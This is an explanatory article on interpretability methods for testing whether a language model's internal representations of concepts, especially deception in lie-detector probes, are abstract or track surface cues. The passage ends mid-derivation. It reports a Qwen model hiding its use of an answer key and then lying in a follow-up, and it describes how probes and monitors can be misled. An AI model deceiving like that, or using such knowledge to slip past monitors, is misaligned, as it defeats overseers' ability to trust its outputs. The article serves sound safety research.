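# Measuring How Abstract a Concept Is Inside a Neural Network

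## What it means for a network to represent a concept abstractly

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. One of its tools is a lie detector for language models, the networks behind chatbots. The detector is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as it writes an answer and scores how likely the answer is to be a lie. Developers want such detectors because a model's text is poor evidence of whether the model is honest.

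The difficulty is that lies tend to occur with other features. They are usually false, they often come from a model instructed to play a character, and words like "lie" or "secret" tend to appear nearby. These features can also occur without a lie, as the sentence *The dog ate my homework* shows. A pupil who owns no dog and says it to escape punishment is lying. If the cat shredded another pupil's homework and that pupil sincerely blames the dog, the sentence is false but not meant to mislead. An actor who says it on stage is playing a character. Someone who says "it would be a lie to claim the dog ate my homework" uses the word "lie" but is being honest.

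An easy way to build a test set for dishonesty is to tell the model to play a pupil who lies to the teacher for every dishonest answer, and to be a helpful assistant for every honest one. A detector of the word "lie" would sort this set without error, but so would a detector of false sentences, of role-play, or of intent to mislead. An accuracy of 100% would therefore not show which of the four someone had built.

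When researchers look for a concept inside a network, the internal state they find may track the concept or only the words that usually go with it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in published detectors. On one model, most of the detectors tested ranked a random honest answer above a random false one 86 to 94% of the time, but two of these fell below the 50% expected from guessing when both kinds of answer shared the same role-play prompt. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas and negative sentiment may also trigger a deception detector.

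### Activations, probes and features

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The dog ate my homework.* becomes six tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. The model assigns each token a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. Most current models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. The activation on "dog" cannot reflect the word "ate", but in later layers the activation on "homework" may encode that somebody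 is making an excuse.

Each activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers. Suppose it had only two, and that these averaged (3, 1) at the end of sentences about dogs and (1, 1) at the end of the same sentences rewritten to be about cats. The difference, (2, 0), is a concept direction, and moving an activation in that direction makes it more dog-like. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode many concepts as directions. In its classic example, the vector from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man".

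A probe finds a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the totals match the labels. The lie detectors above are probes of this kind. The procedure does not favour the concept the researcher had in mind over another property that fits the labels equally well.

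Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* because single neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a second network on 8 billion activations to express each one as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of up to 131,072. Each dictionary entry, called an SAE feature, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. For the token "dog", the active features might include one for dogs, one for pets and one for nouns that follow "the".

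A person or another model assigns names like these afterwards by looking at the texts where the feature is strongest, so the names are guesses about what the feature responds to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a feature that becomes active whenever a certain bridge comes up is sensitive to the bridge, but that this alone does not make it *about* the bridge in the way a person's concept is. Measures of abstraction mostly test sensitivity, and "represent" here means only that kind of sensitivity.

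### Four senses of "abstract"

Psychologists noticed that the word "abstract" is ambiguous long before interpretability researchers did. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, warned against assuming "just one notion of abstraction". Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, compared two notions, how easily people can perceive a thing (a banana is easier to perceive than justice) and how specific its category is (a rocking chair is more specific than furniture). *Fundamentalism*, for instance, is fairly specific but impossible to touch. Across 13,518 English nouns, the two measures correlated at only 0.27 to 0.36, depending on how specificity was scored.

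Researchers use the word "abstract" in at least four ways when they describe neural networks. The lie detector depends above all on one of these, independence of surface form, which includes wording, format, language, notation and medium. A representation of *dog* has this property, called invariance, if it stays the same for the homework sentence, its French translation and a cartoon of the event. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) defines an abstract encoding as one that stays the same through every change of language, format or medium that preserves the concept. In practice invariance is a matter of degree. The best encodings in that paper had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

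A concept can also be called abstract because it covers a broad category. In this sense, *animal* is more abstract than *dog*, and *dog* is more abstract than *poodle*. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue, 2024) uses the word this way and looks for traces of such category relations in the attention patterns of BERT, an early language model.

Some concepts are relations, such as "opposite of" and "cause of". Hot and cold are opposites, and so are big and small, though the two pairs have nothing visible in common. In the homework sentence, the dog's appetite is supposed to be the cause of the missing work, although no word like "because" appears.

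Deep learning researchers have long used "abstract" in their own sense, to describe a representation that the network computes far from the input. In this sense, a face is more abstract than a shape, which is more abstract than a pixel. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) uses the word this way and describes measuring abstraction in deep networks as an open question.

A concept's breadth and relational content depend only on the concept itself, so we could determine them from a good dictionary. We have to measure the network to determine independence of form and distance from the input, because these depend on how that particular network encodes the concept.

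Cases where the four do not coincide are easy to find. A representation of *dog* may stay the same across every language and still be narrow. The extreme example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The feature represents exactly one object, but according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages.

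A punctuation detector, by contrast, is broad but shallow. It responds to commas, colons and full stops in texts on any subject, and the network can compute it from the token alone. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sorts SAE features into concepts and surface patterns. It treats punctuation, fixed phrases and markup as surface rules, and does not classify a feature as a concept if one such rule is enough to explain it.

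A network's encoding of a relational concept may depend on the form in which the concept appears. In a 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues found fairly stable encodings of "antonym" and "category" but none of "previous" and "next". Activations for those last two concepts grouped by familiar lists, such as weekdays and the alphabet, or by whether the items were words or letters. They searched only for linear encodings, so "previous" and "next" may have stable encodings of another kind.

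Depth does not guarantee invariance either. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared attention heads that encode a relation across formats with heads that drive the model's answers. The two groups are in similar layers, but when the same relation appears in open-ended and multiple-choice form, the answer-driving heads produce nearly orthogonal vectors, meaning the vectors have almost no direction in common. The paper describes these heads as encoding something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", which is less abstract than "antonym".

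Two senses of abstractness, how deep a feature is in the network and how many kinds of input it responds to, sometimes increase together. In a model of hospital records, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that 45.7% of the features at layer 0 responded to a single type of token, whereas by layer 6 the average feature responded to 29.9 types. This is a trend over thousands of features in one model, and a poor basis for inferring any one feature's breadth from its layer.

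### The candidate measures and the case against a single score

| Measure | What the researcher does | Sense of "abstract" it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Token checks | Insert a feature's favourite words into unrelated text and see whether it becomes active. | Independence of form: a strong response counts against it |
| Stability across surface forms | Reword or reformat a text, keep the concept, and compare the activations. | Independence of form |
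| Sharing across languages and modalities | Present the concept in other languages or as a picture and look for the same features or directions. | Independence of form, under larger changes |
| Reuse in new combinations | Train a probe on some combinations of conditions and test it on combinations it has not met. | Independence of form, extended to whatever else the text is about |
| Layer depth | Record the layer at which the concept first becomes readable. | Distance from the input |
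| Place in a feature hierarchy | Check whether a feature for *animal* is active wherever a feature for *dog* or *cat* is. | Breadth of category |
| Nonlocality | Measure how widely the tokens that influence a feature spread over the text. | Distance from the input, counted in context instead of layers |
| Intervention | Change the representation and watch the output. | None of the four: it tests whether the model uses the representation |

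None of the measures in the table are specific to relational concepts. Researchers also apply the tests of form to relations, as with the antonyms above. The test of reuse is based on a competing definition of abstractness. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines a concept as abstract to the extent that its direction is the same in different contexts. For example, the direction from circle to square would be parallel for red shapes and blue shapes. In the same network, a concept's direction could be the same across colours but differ across languages.

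*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes nonlocality, the nearest thing to a single score for abstractness. Nonlocality is low if one token determines whether a feature becomes active, and high if many tokens contribute. A feature for the name "Robert" scores at the bottom of the scale, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores near the top. The score needs no labels and no second model as judge. Given one feature that depends on context and one that a single token can trigger, it is higher for the context-dependent feature 73 to 84% of the time.

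But nonlocality agrees only modestly with other measures. Over roughly a hundred features, its rank correlation with stability under paraphrase was 0.27, so each ranking explains about 7% of the variance in the other. Its correlation with susceptibility to inserted trigger words was −0.46 at its strongest, which corresponds to about 21% of the variance. Noise in the tests probably weakens these correlations, but some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. For example, a feature that responds to "dog", "chien" and "Hund" needs only one token each time, so it would correctly score low on nonlocality and high on sharing across languages.

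Even within one sense of "abstract", two methods can give opposite impressions of how abstractly a network represents concepts. *Beyond Language* (2026) compared activations for 18 concepts in several surface forms. Similarity between activations followed form far more than concept. The correlation with form was 0.43 to 0.53, and the correlation with concept peaked at 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model. Yet a probe that had to recognise the concept across a change of form succeeded up to 60.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Both results can hold because a similarity score reflects everything the activation encodes, which is mostly form, while a probe can pick out the few directions that carry the concept.

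Whether a model relies on an abstract representation is a separate question from whether it has one. Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by invariance and by effect on the answer, and the top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any of the four models they tested. A score that averaged the two measures would give both groups of heads middling marks and hide the difference between them.

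Combining these properties into one number therefore requires deciding how much each should count, which depends on the use. For a lie detector, independence of form should count heavily and breadth hardly at all. But even complete independence of form would not be enough, because a direction could track falsehood rather than deceptive intent. Such a direction could work the same way across languages, formats and speakers and still flag the pupil who sincerely but wrongly blamed the dog. Separating falsehood from deceptive intent requires texts in which each occurs without the other. It also helps to know what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on cases where the transcript alone does not show whether the model believes its own statement.

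## Stating the claim and building a crossed set of test texts

The claim "this direction represents deception" is too vague to test. Testing it requires first deciding what counts as deception, what else could produce the same result, and which numbers inside the network to read. These decisions should be made before gathering texts, because texts gathered first usually contain their own correlations.

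### Defining the concept and listing its correlates

Two people who apply the definition to the same text should agree on its label without looking at the network. Nobody can see deceptive intent directly, so the definition has to rest on facts from the text or the experiment. In a story about the pupil, those facts could be that she owns no dog and will escape punishment if the teacher believes her.

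With a language model, the evidence can come from its answers when it has no reason to mislead. In one example from *Telling FIBS*, a Qwen model answered C to a question all ten times without a hint. It answered C again when a hint pointed to C, but argued for D when a hint pointed to D. Both times its reasoning mentioned the answer key, but its visible answer did not. The researchers then asked a follow-up question and filled in the reply "Yes", which was true after the first hint and a lie after the second. Because the honest and deceptive transcripts end in the same word, the reply alone cannot show which one is deceptive.

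An observable definition can still tie a concept to particular words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations show what a request will require of an AI agent, such as looking something up or making a booking. One of their labels is whether the request changes anything in the outside world, and they assign it by the verb. "Find a hotel" does not count as a change, even if the user means to book a room later. This rule makes the labels easy to reproduce, but a detector of words like "book" could follow them quite well. The equivalent mistake for deception would be to label a text deceptive whenever the speaker admits to lying.

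The next step is to list the token-level correlates and anything else that could predict the label. For lie detectors, von Klinski and colleagues consider whether the model wrote the text, whether honest and deceptive texts share a persona, how likely the wording is, what the persona believes and whether the model is complying with an instruction. Length, topic and tone belong on the list too. A classifier trained only on word counts can reveal more correlates. If it gives "teacher" a large weight, the deceptive texts mention teachers too often.

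### Four cells for deception

Crossing means collecting texts for every combination of the concept and a correlate. If the concept is deceptive intent and the correlate is words like "lying", there are four combinations, or cells, because each can be present or absent. The table compares a skewed set of 100 texts, in which the words usually accompany the intent, with a crossed set.

| Cell | Example | Skewed set | Crossed set |
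|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with telltale words | A pupil who owns no dog: "I'm not lying, the dog ate my homework." | 45 | 25 |
| Deceptive, without them | The same pupil: "The dog ate my homework." | 5 | 25 |
| Honest, with telltale words | A pupil who watched it happen: "I'm not lying, the dog ate my homework." | 5 | 25 |
| Honest, without them | The same pupil: "The dog ate my homework." | 45 | 25 |

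A detector of the word "lying" flags the first and third rows. On the skewed set, it correctly classifies 45 deceptive texts and 45 honest ones, so it scores 90%. On the crossed set, it correctly classifies 25 of each and scores 50%, which is chance. A detector of intent would score 100% on both sets.

Many detectors probably respond to a mixture of deceptive intent and telltale words. Suppose one flags a text only if it contains both. It misses every liar who avoids the words, and scores 95% on the skewed set and 75% on the crossed one. A detector that flags a text if it contains *either* gets the same two scores, but its only mistakes are to flag honest pupils who use the words. Researchers should report the accuracy in each cell, because overall accuracy does not distinguish these detectors.

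Cell accuracies also help when the set is skewed. The word detector scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% in the four cells, so its average is 50% even when the cells differ in size. But accuracies are noisy in small cells, since one text in a cell of five changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Honest texts with the telltale features of deception are the hardest to find. Gupta and colleagues made some by asking the model for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", by giving it a persona such as a medieval peasant, and by having it recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. If all the recitals are honest, however, being a recital becomes a new correlate of honesty, so the set would also need deceptive recitals, such as a phone scammer reading from a script.

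The four cells in the table have another gap. Every deceptive statement in them is false and every honest one is true, so a detector of falsehood would score 100% at identifying deception. Adding truth as a third factor gives eight cells. In one, a pupil sincerely but wrongly blames the dog. In another, a pupil who thinks she left her homework on the bus tries to deceive the teacher by blaming the dog, without knowing that the dog really did eat it.

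Each further yes-or-no correlate doubles the number of cells. Crossing the concept with five correlates gives 64 cells, or 1,600 texts at 25 per cell. It usually takes less work to cross only the two or three most worrying correlates and hold the others constant.

Choo and colleagues crossed three yes-or-no properties of a request, which gave eight classes. In half of their training data, every scenario supplied one request of each class, so the subject of a request did not reveal its class. On 920 ordinary test requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 94.02% of the time, compared with 83.26% for a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs. They then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a question about live inventory, but the request itself included the number.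 Accuracy fell to 60.45% for the probe and 38.64% for the word classifier. The probe therefore uses something beyond individual words, but misleading wording reduced its accuracy by about 34 points, a weakness the ordinary test did not reveal.

### Neuron, feature, direction, subspace or head

The claim must also specify which object inside the network it is about. For a detector, this is usually a concept direction, because a probe can find one from a few hundred labelled texts even if the concept is spread over thousands of numbers. However, the probe may instead find a direction for something that correlates with the concept.

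An SAE feature exists before anyone labels the test texts, so it cannot have been fitted to correlates in a particular test set. But it depends on how the autoencoder was built. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that constraints on an autoencoder's design change how much its features overlap, and cites work in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries of features. A feature measured in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart after retraining.

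Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces. An autoencoder may cover such a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. Someone who tests a single feature might find a narrow detector of mild weather and miss that the model represents temperature as a whole. For graded concepts like these, it is better to test a subspace, a small group of directions that together contain the curve.

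Attention heads, which connect one token with another, suit relations such as the antonyms that Opiełka and colleagues studied.

The remaining candidate is the single neuron, a hidden unit in one of the multilayer perceptrons. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Using neurons requires neither labels nor a second network. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, but some returned to neurons in late 2026.

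In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still be counted, and on what qualifies as one job. The essay also describes how a neuron can become more abstract during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

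A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The paper's opening example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Judged by its output, this neuron has a single meaning, but the two contexts share a word rather than an idea. A neuron can be easy to describe without being abstract, so researchers need a crossed set to test neurons as much as to test probes.

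The same goes for the supporting evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Given a neuron's written description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the description "Colorado" would pass whether the neuron responds to the name or the place. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

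Another objection is that models need too many neurons per token for anyone to read, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons needed per token to stay within the same increase in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

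Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally recognise harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. It is therefore sensible to use a probe for detection and then check which neurons contribute to its direction.

### Which token to read

A text of 100 tokens has 100 activations at every layer, so researchers must state which ones their claim covers. Choo and colleagues read activations only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, when the activation can reflect the whole request. This works if the concept is settled by then, but it would miss a lie that the model only begins to construct in the middle of its answer.

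Averaging over all the tokens avoids having to guess where to look, but it can dilute a local signal. If a direction scores 5 on the two tokens where a lie happens and 0 on the other 98, the average is 0.1, which ordinary variation between texts could easily hide. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same lie would average 0.5, so the score also depends on length. Taking the highest score gives 5 in both cases, but a single quoted "lie" could also produce a 5 in an honest text.

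The token position used to train a probe matters too. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a probe whose direction comes from a single token, the "Yes" or "No" that follows the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its users then apply it to every token of an ordinary response and combine the scores. The claim that the direction means the same thing on those tokens needs its own test.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

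A probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks trained to track whether a count is odd or even. With shuffled labels, average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the correct labels reached at least 99.97%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder check. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn this by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

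selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task barely changed.

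*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method. It concludes that random labels do not guarantee that only the probe can solve the control task, because the network's representations may help. The paper tested a technique that uses the language model itself as the probe. The technique scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, even though another test in the paper showed that it had little ability to learn the task on its own.

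A larger problem for abstraction is that a probe can have high selectivity while reading only a correlate of the property. On the skewed deception set, a probe that reads only the word "lying" scores 90% with the real labels and about 50% after a full shuffle, so it has a respectable selectivity of 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself, but that inference fails on this set.

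The remedy is to shuffle labels only among texts that share the correlate. After such a shuffle, 45 of the 50 skewed texts with telltale words are still labeled "deceptive", and 45 of the 50 without them are still labeled "honest". The word detector scores 90% on this control as well, so its selectivity drops to zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to token position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than controls with labels shuffled within each position. The average advantage was 0.263 in a Qwen model and 0.284 in a Llama model.

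### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

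Their test repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and counts the copies, *k*, that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value, which is small if random networks rarely do as well, is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the result is 1/101 (about 0.01) if no copy matches the trained network and 8/101 (about 0.08) if seven do.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. This is probably largely because the probes used activations averaged over each sentence. A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so the average preserves much of the information about which words occurred, and the word "awful" is often enough to identify a bad review. For parts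 of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A layer that doesn't beat them may still contain the information, but the input already made that information available, so it can't be attributed to training.

SAE features need this baseline too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with real or random weights. In many settings, the features from both were about equally easy for another model to describe. They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over distinct tokens. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four different tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, whereas features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

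### Topics, tone and the style of the writer

A test set should include topics absent from the probe's training data. Choo and colleagues reserved five of their 25 subject areas for testing and kept all eight requests from each scenario on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe could detect a familiar scenario instead of the concept.

Length, tone and sentiment are easier to match than to cross. For each deceptive text, the researcher looks for an honest one that is about as long, as anxious and as negative. A classifier given only these three measurements should then score close to 50%. If it scores 70%, the matching has failed, and a probe could pick up the same difference.

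Language models now write many of these texts, and their style can also correlate with the concept being tested. For example, a researcher might start with texts written by people and find too few lies without telltale words. The researcher then asks one model to paraphrase other lies to remove those words. Each cell now has 25 texts, but all 25 lies without telltale words share that model's phrasing. A detector that flags either telltale words or the model's style classifies every deceptive text and half of the honest ones correctly. It scores 75% without detecting intent, on a set where a detector of telltale words alone should score 50%.

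The benchmark half of Choo and colleagues' training data has a milder version of this problem. Requests that only look something up come from four existing question collections, while requests that change something come from a fifth, with GPT-4.1-mini filling the gaps. A request's style therefore partly predicts its label. In the other half, one model wrote the requests for all eight classes, so its style cannot distinguish them.

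A word-count classifier that beats guessing on a supposedly crossed set is a warning sign. To fix this, one model can rewrite the texts in all four cells, with a second model's rewrites kept for testing. If a probe does well on the first model's texts and poorly on the second's, it has probably learned a writing style.

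## Checking whether a few words explain the signal

Before running tests that take more work, researchers can check whether a few words explain what a feature or probe responds to. They can add the suspected words to texts that lack the concept, or keep the words and change what the text means. A lie detector fails the first check if its score jumps when someone inserts "secret" into a cake recipe, and the second if it flags "The dog likes to lie by the fire".

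The check that takes the least compute is to classify the text by its surface features, without using the network. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that separate a model's high-reward reasoning from its low-reward reasoning, and found a small subset that did so quite sharply. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts also separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Three cues alone (length, a properly closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer) reached 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so that cue alone gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.65. The features therefore largely tracked whether a solution was complete rather than how well the model had reasoned.

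### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

A word-count classifier can show that words *could* explain a signal, but to find out whether they do, researchers have to change the words and measure the feature again. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that supposedly represent reasoning. Earlier papers had identified such features because they are more active on chains of thought, in which a model writes out its steps, than on ordinary text. But chains of thought are also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let".

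Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. It must activate reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text (reasoning specificity). It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "let us consider" (non-spurious correlation). And it must respond about the same way when a paraphrase changes the tone and vocabulary but keeps the logic (semantic invariance).

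They first searched for features that meet the first criterion. They sampled 1,000 chains of thought, about either mathematics problems or general questions, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded every feature's highest activation on it. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

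The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the two groups. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a spread of 2.5, its d is 0.8. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Across the 14 main configurations (seven combinations of model and layer, each with two collections of reasoning), the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues then found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, and inserted them into ordinary text in eight ways. In some, they put three tokens at the start of a text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted whole pairs or triples, or kept a token together with the words that often precede it. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d,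 and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Equivalent AUROC | Candidates in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | below 0.56 | 364 (26%) |

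The AUROC here is the chance that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random unaltered one, assuming activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The first three classes also require statistical significance, but with 500 texts per group an effect of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002, so this condition hardly matters.

Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Adding eight configurations, with three more models and two other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43 to 96% across all 22.

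These percentages depend heavily on the lowest threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, with general questions, 43 of the 100 candidates reached 0.2, but only one reached 0.8. Comparing the effects of the inserted tokens and real reasoning is more informative. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with mathematics problems, the inserted tokens had an average effect of 1.41 and real reasoning 0.89, so a few words moved these features more than reasoning did. In the Gemma 2 2B example, the averages were 0.21 and 0.60. Words explain a good part of the signal there too, but probably not most of it.

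The experiment would also be stronger with a control for the disruption caused by inserting words. Ma and colleagues compared altered texts with untouched ones, so the effects they measured include any effect of adding three unrelated words. In the configuration they examined most closely, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features, and some features may respond to the oddness of a text that opens with three disconnected words. Inserting random words of similar frequency into another 500 texts would measure this effect.

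Token insertion works only for concepts, such as reasoning and deceptive intent, that can be absent from a text even when it contains the usual words for them. Inserting "wait" into a cake recipe does not make it an example of reasoning, and inserting "lie" does not mean its author intends to deceive anyone. The test does not work for dogs, because a recipe with "dog" inserted now mentions a dog, and even a perfectly abstract feature for dogs should respond.

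### Searching for counterexamples

About a quarter of the main candidate features did not respond to inserted tokens, but they could still depend on a longer pattern, such as a writing style. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each configuration, 248 in total, and used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples.

Gemini received a feature's top tokens and a few reasoning texts that strongly activated it, with the activation on each token. It proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, then wrote five texts that fit the pattern without involving reasoning and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5%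 of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

It classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and none of the 126 it examined in the eight further configurations. One feature in Gemma 3 4B seemed to detect the phrase "First, I need to". The feature was about as active when the writer needed to wipe a table as when the writer was solving a problem. It did not respond when a calculation of how many stamps were left in a collection was paraphrased without the phrase.

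Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, the writer works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, the writer tries to figure out which car tyre looks low. Both writers are drawing conclusions from evidence, so a reasoning feature arguably should respond. The paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they may lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. One replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a plain statement about where the risks are greatest. If that change removed the reasoning, the feature should be inactive. Gemini wrote the texts and also judged the features, so it would help to have people label the texts without seeing the activations.

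The rule for stopping is also strict. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the search would find three false positives 89% of the time. A feature could fail despite being right about most texts, even texts designed to fool it. In practice, the search usually ended much sooner. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% needed one or two. For those features, at least three attempts of each kind succeeded out of ten or fewer, which is too many to dismiss as rare errors.

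A more serious objection is that the search may have eliminated a poor set of candidates while better ones lay further down the ranking. A feature for reasoning in general should be among the top 100 for both mathematics and general questions, but at the six Gemma 3 layers in the main experiments, the two lists had only 11 to 32 features in common. This suggests that the ranking partly reflected the style of each collection. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens may have made this worse, because chains of thought often open by restating the question and announcing a plan.

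### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to follow cues. They model an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the strength of this variation.

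A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h with as little total feature activation as possible, and λ sets the penalty on that activation. If its dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the k directions, the best solution shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

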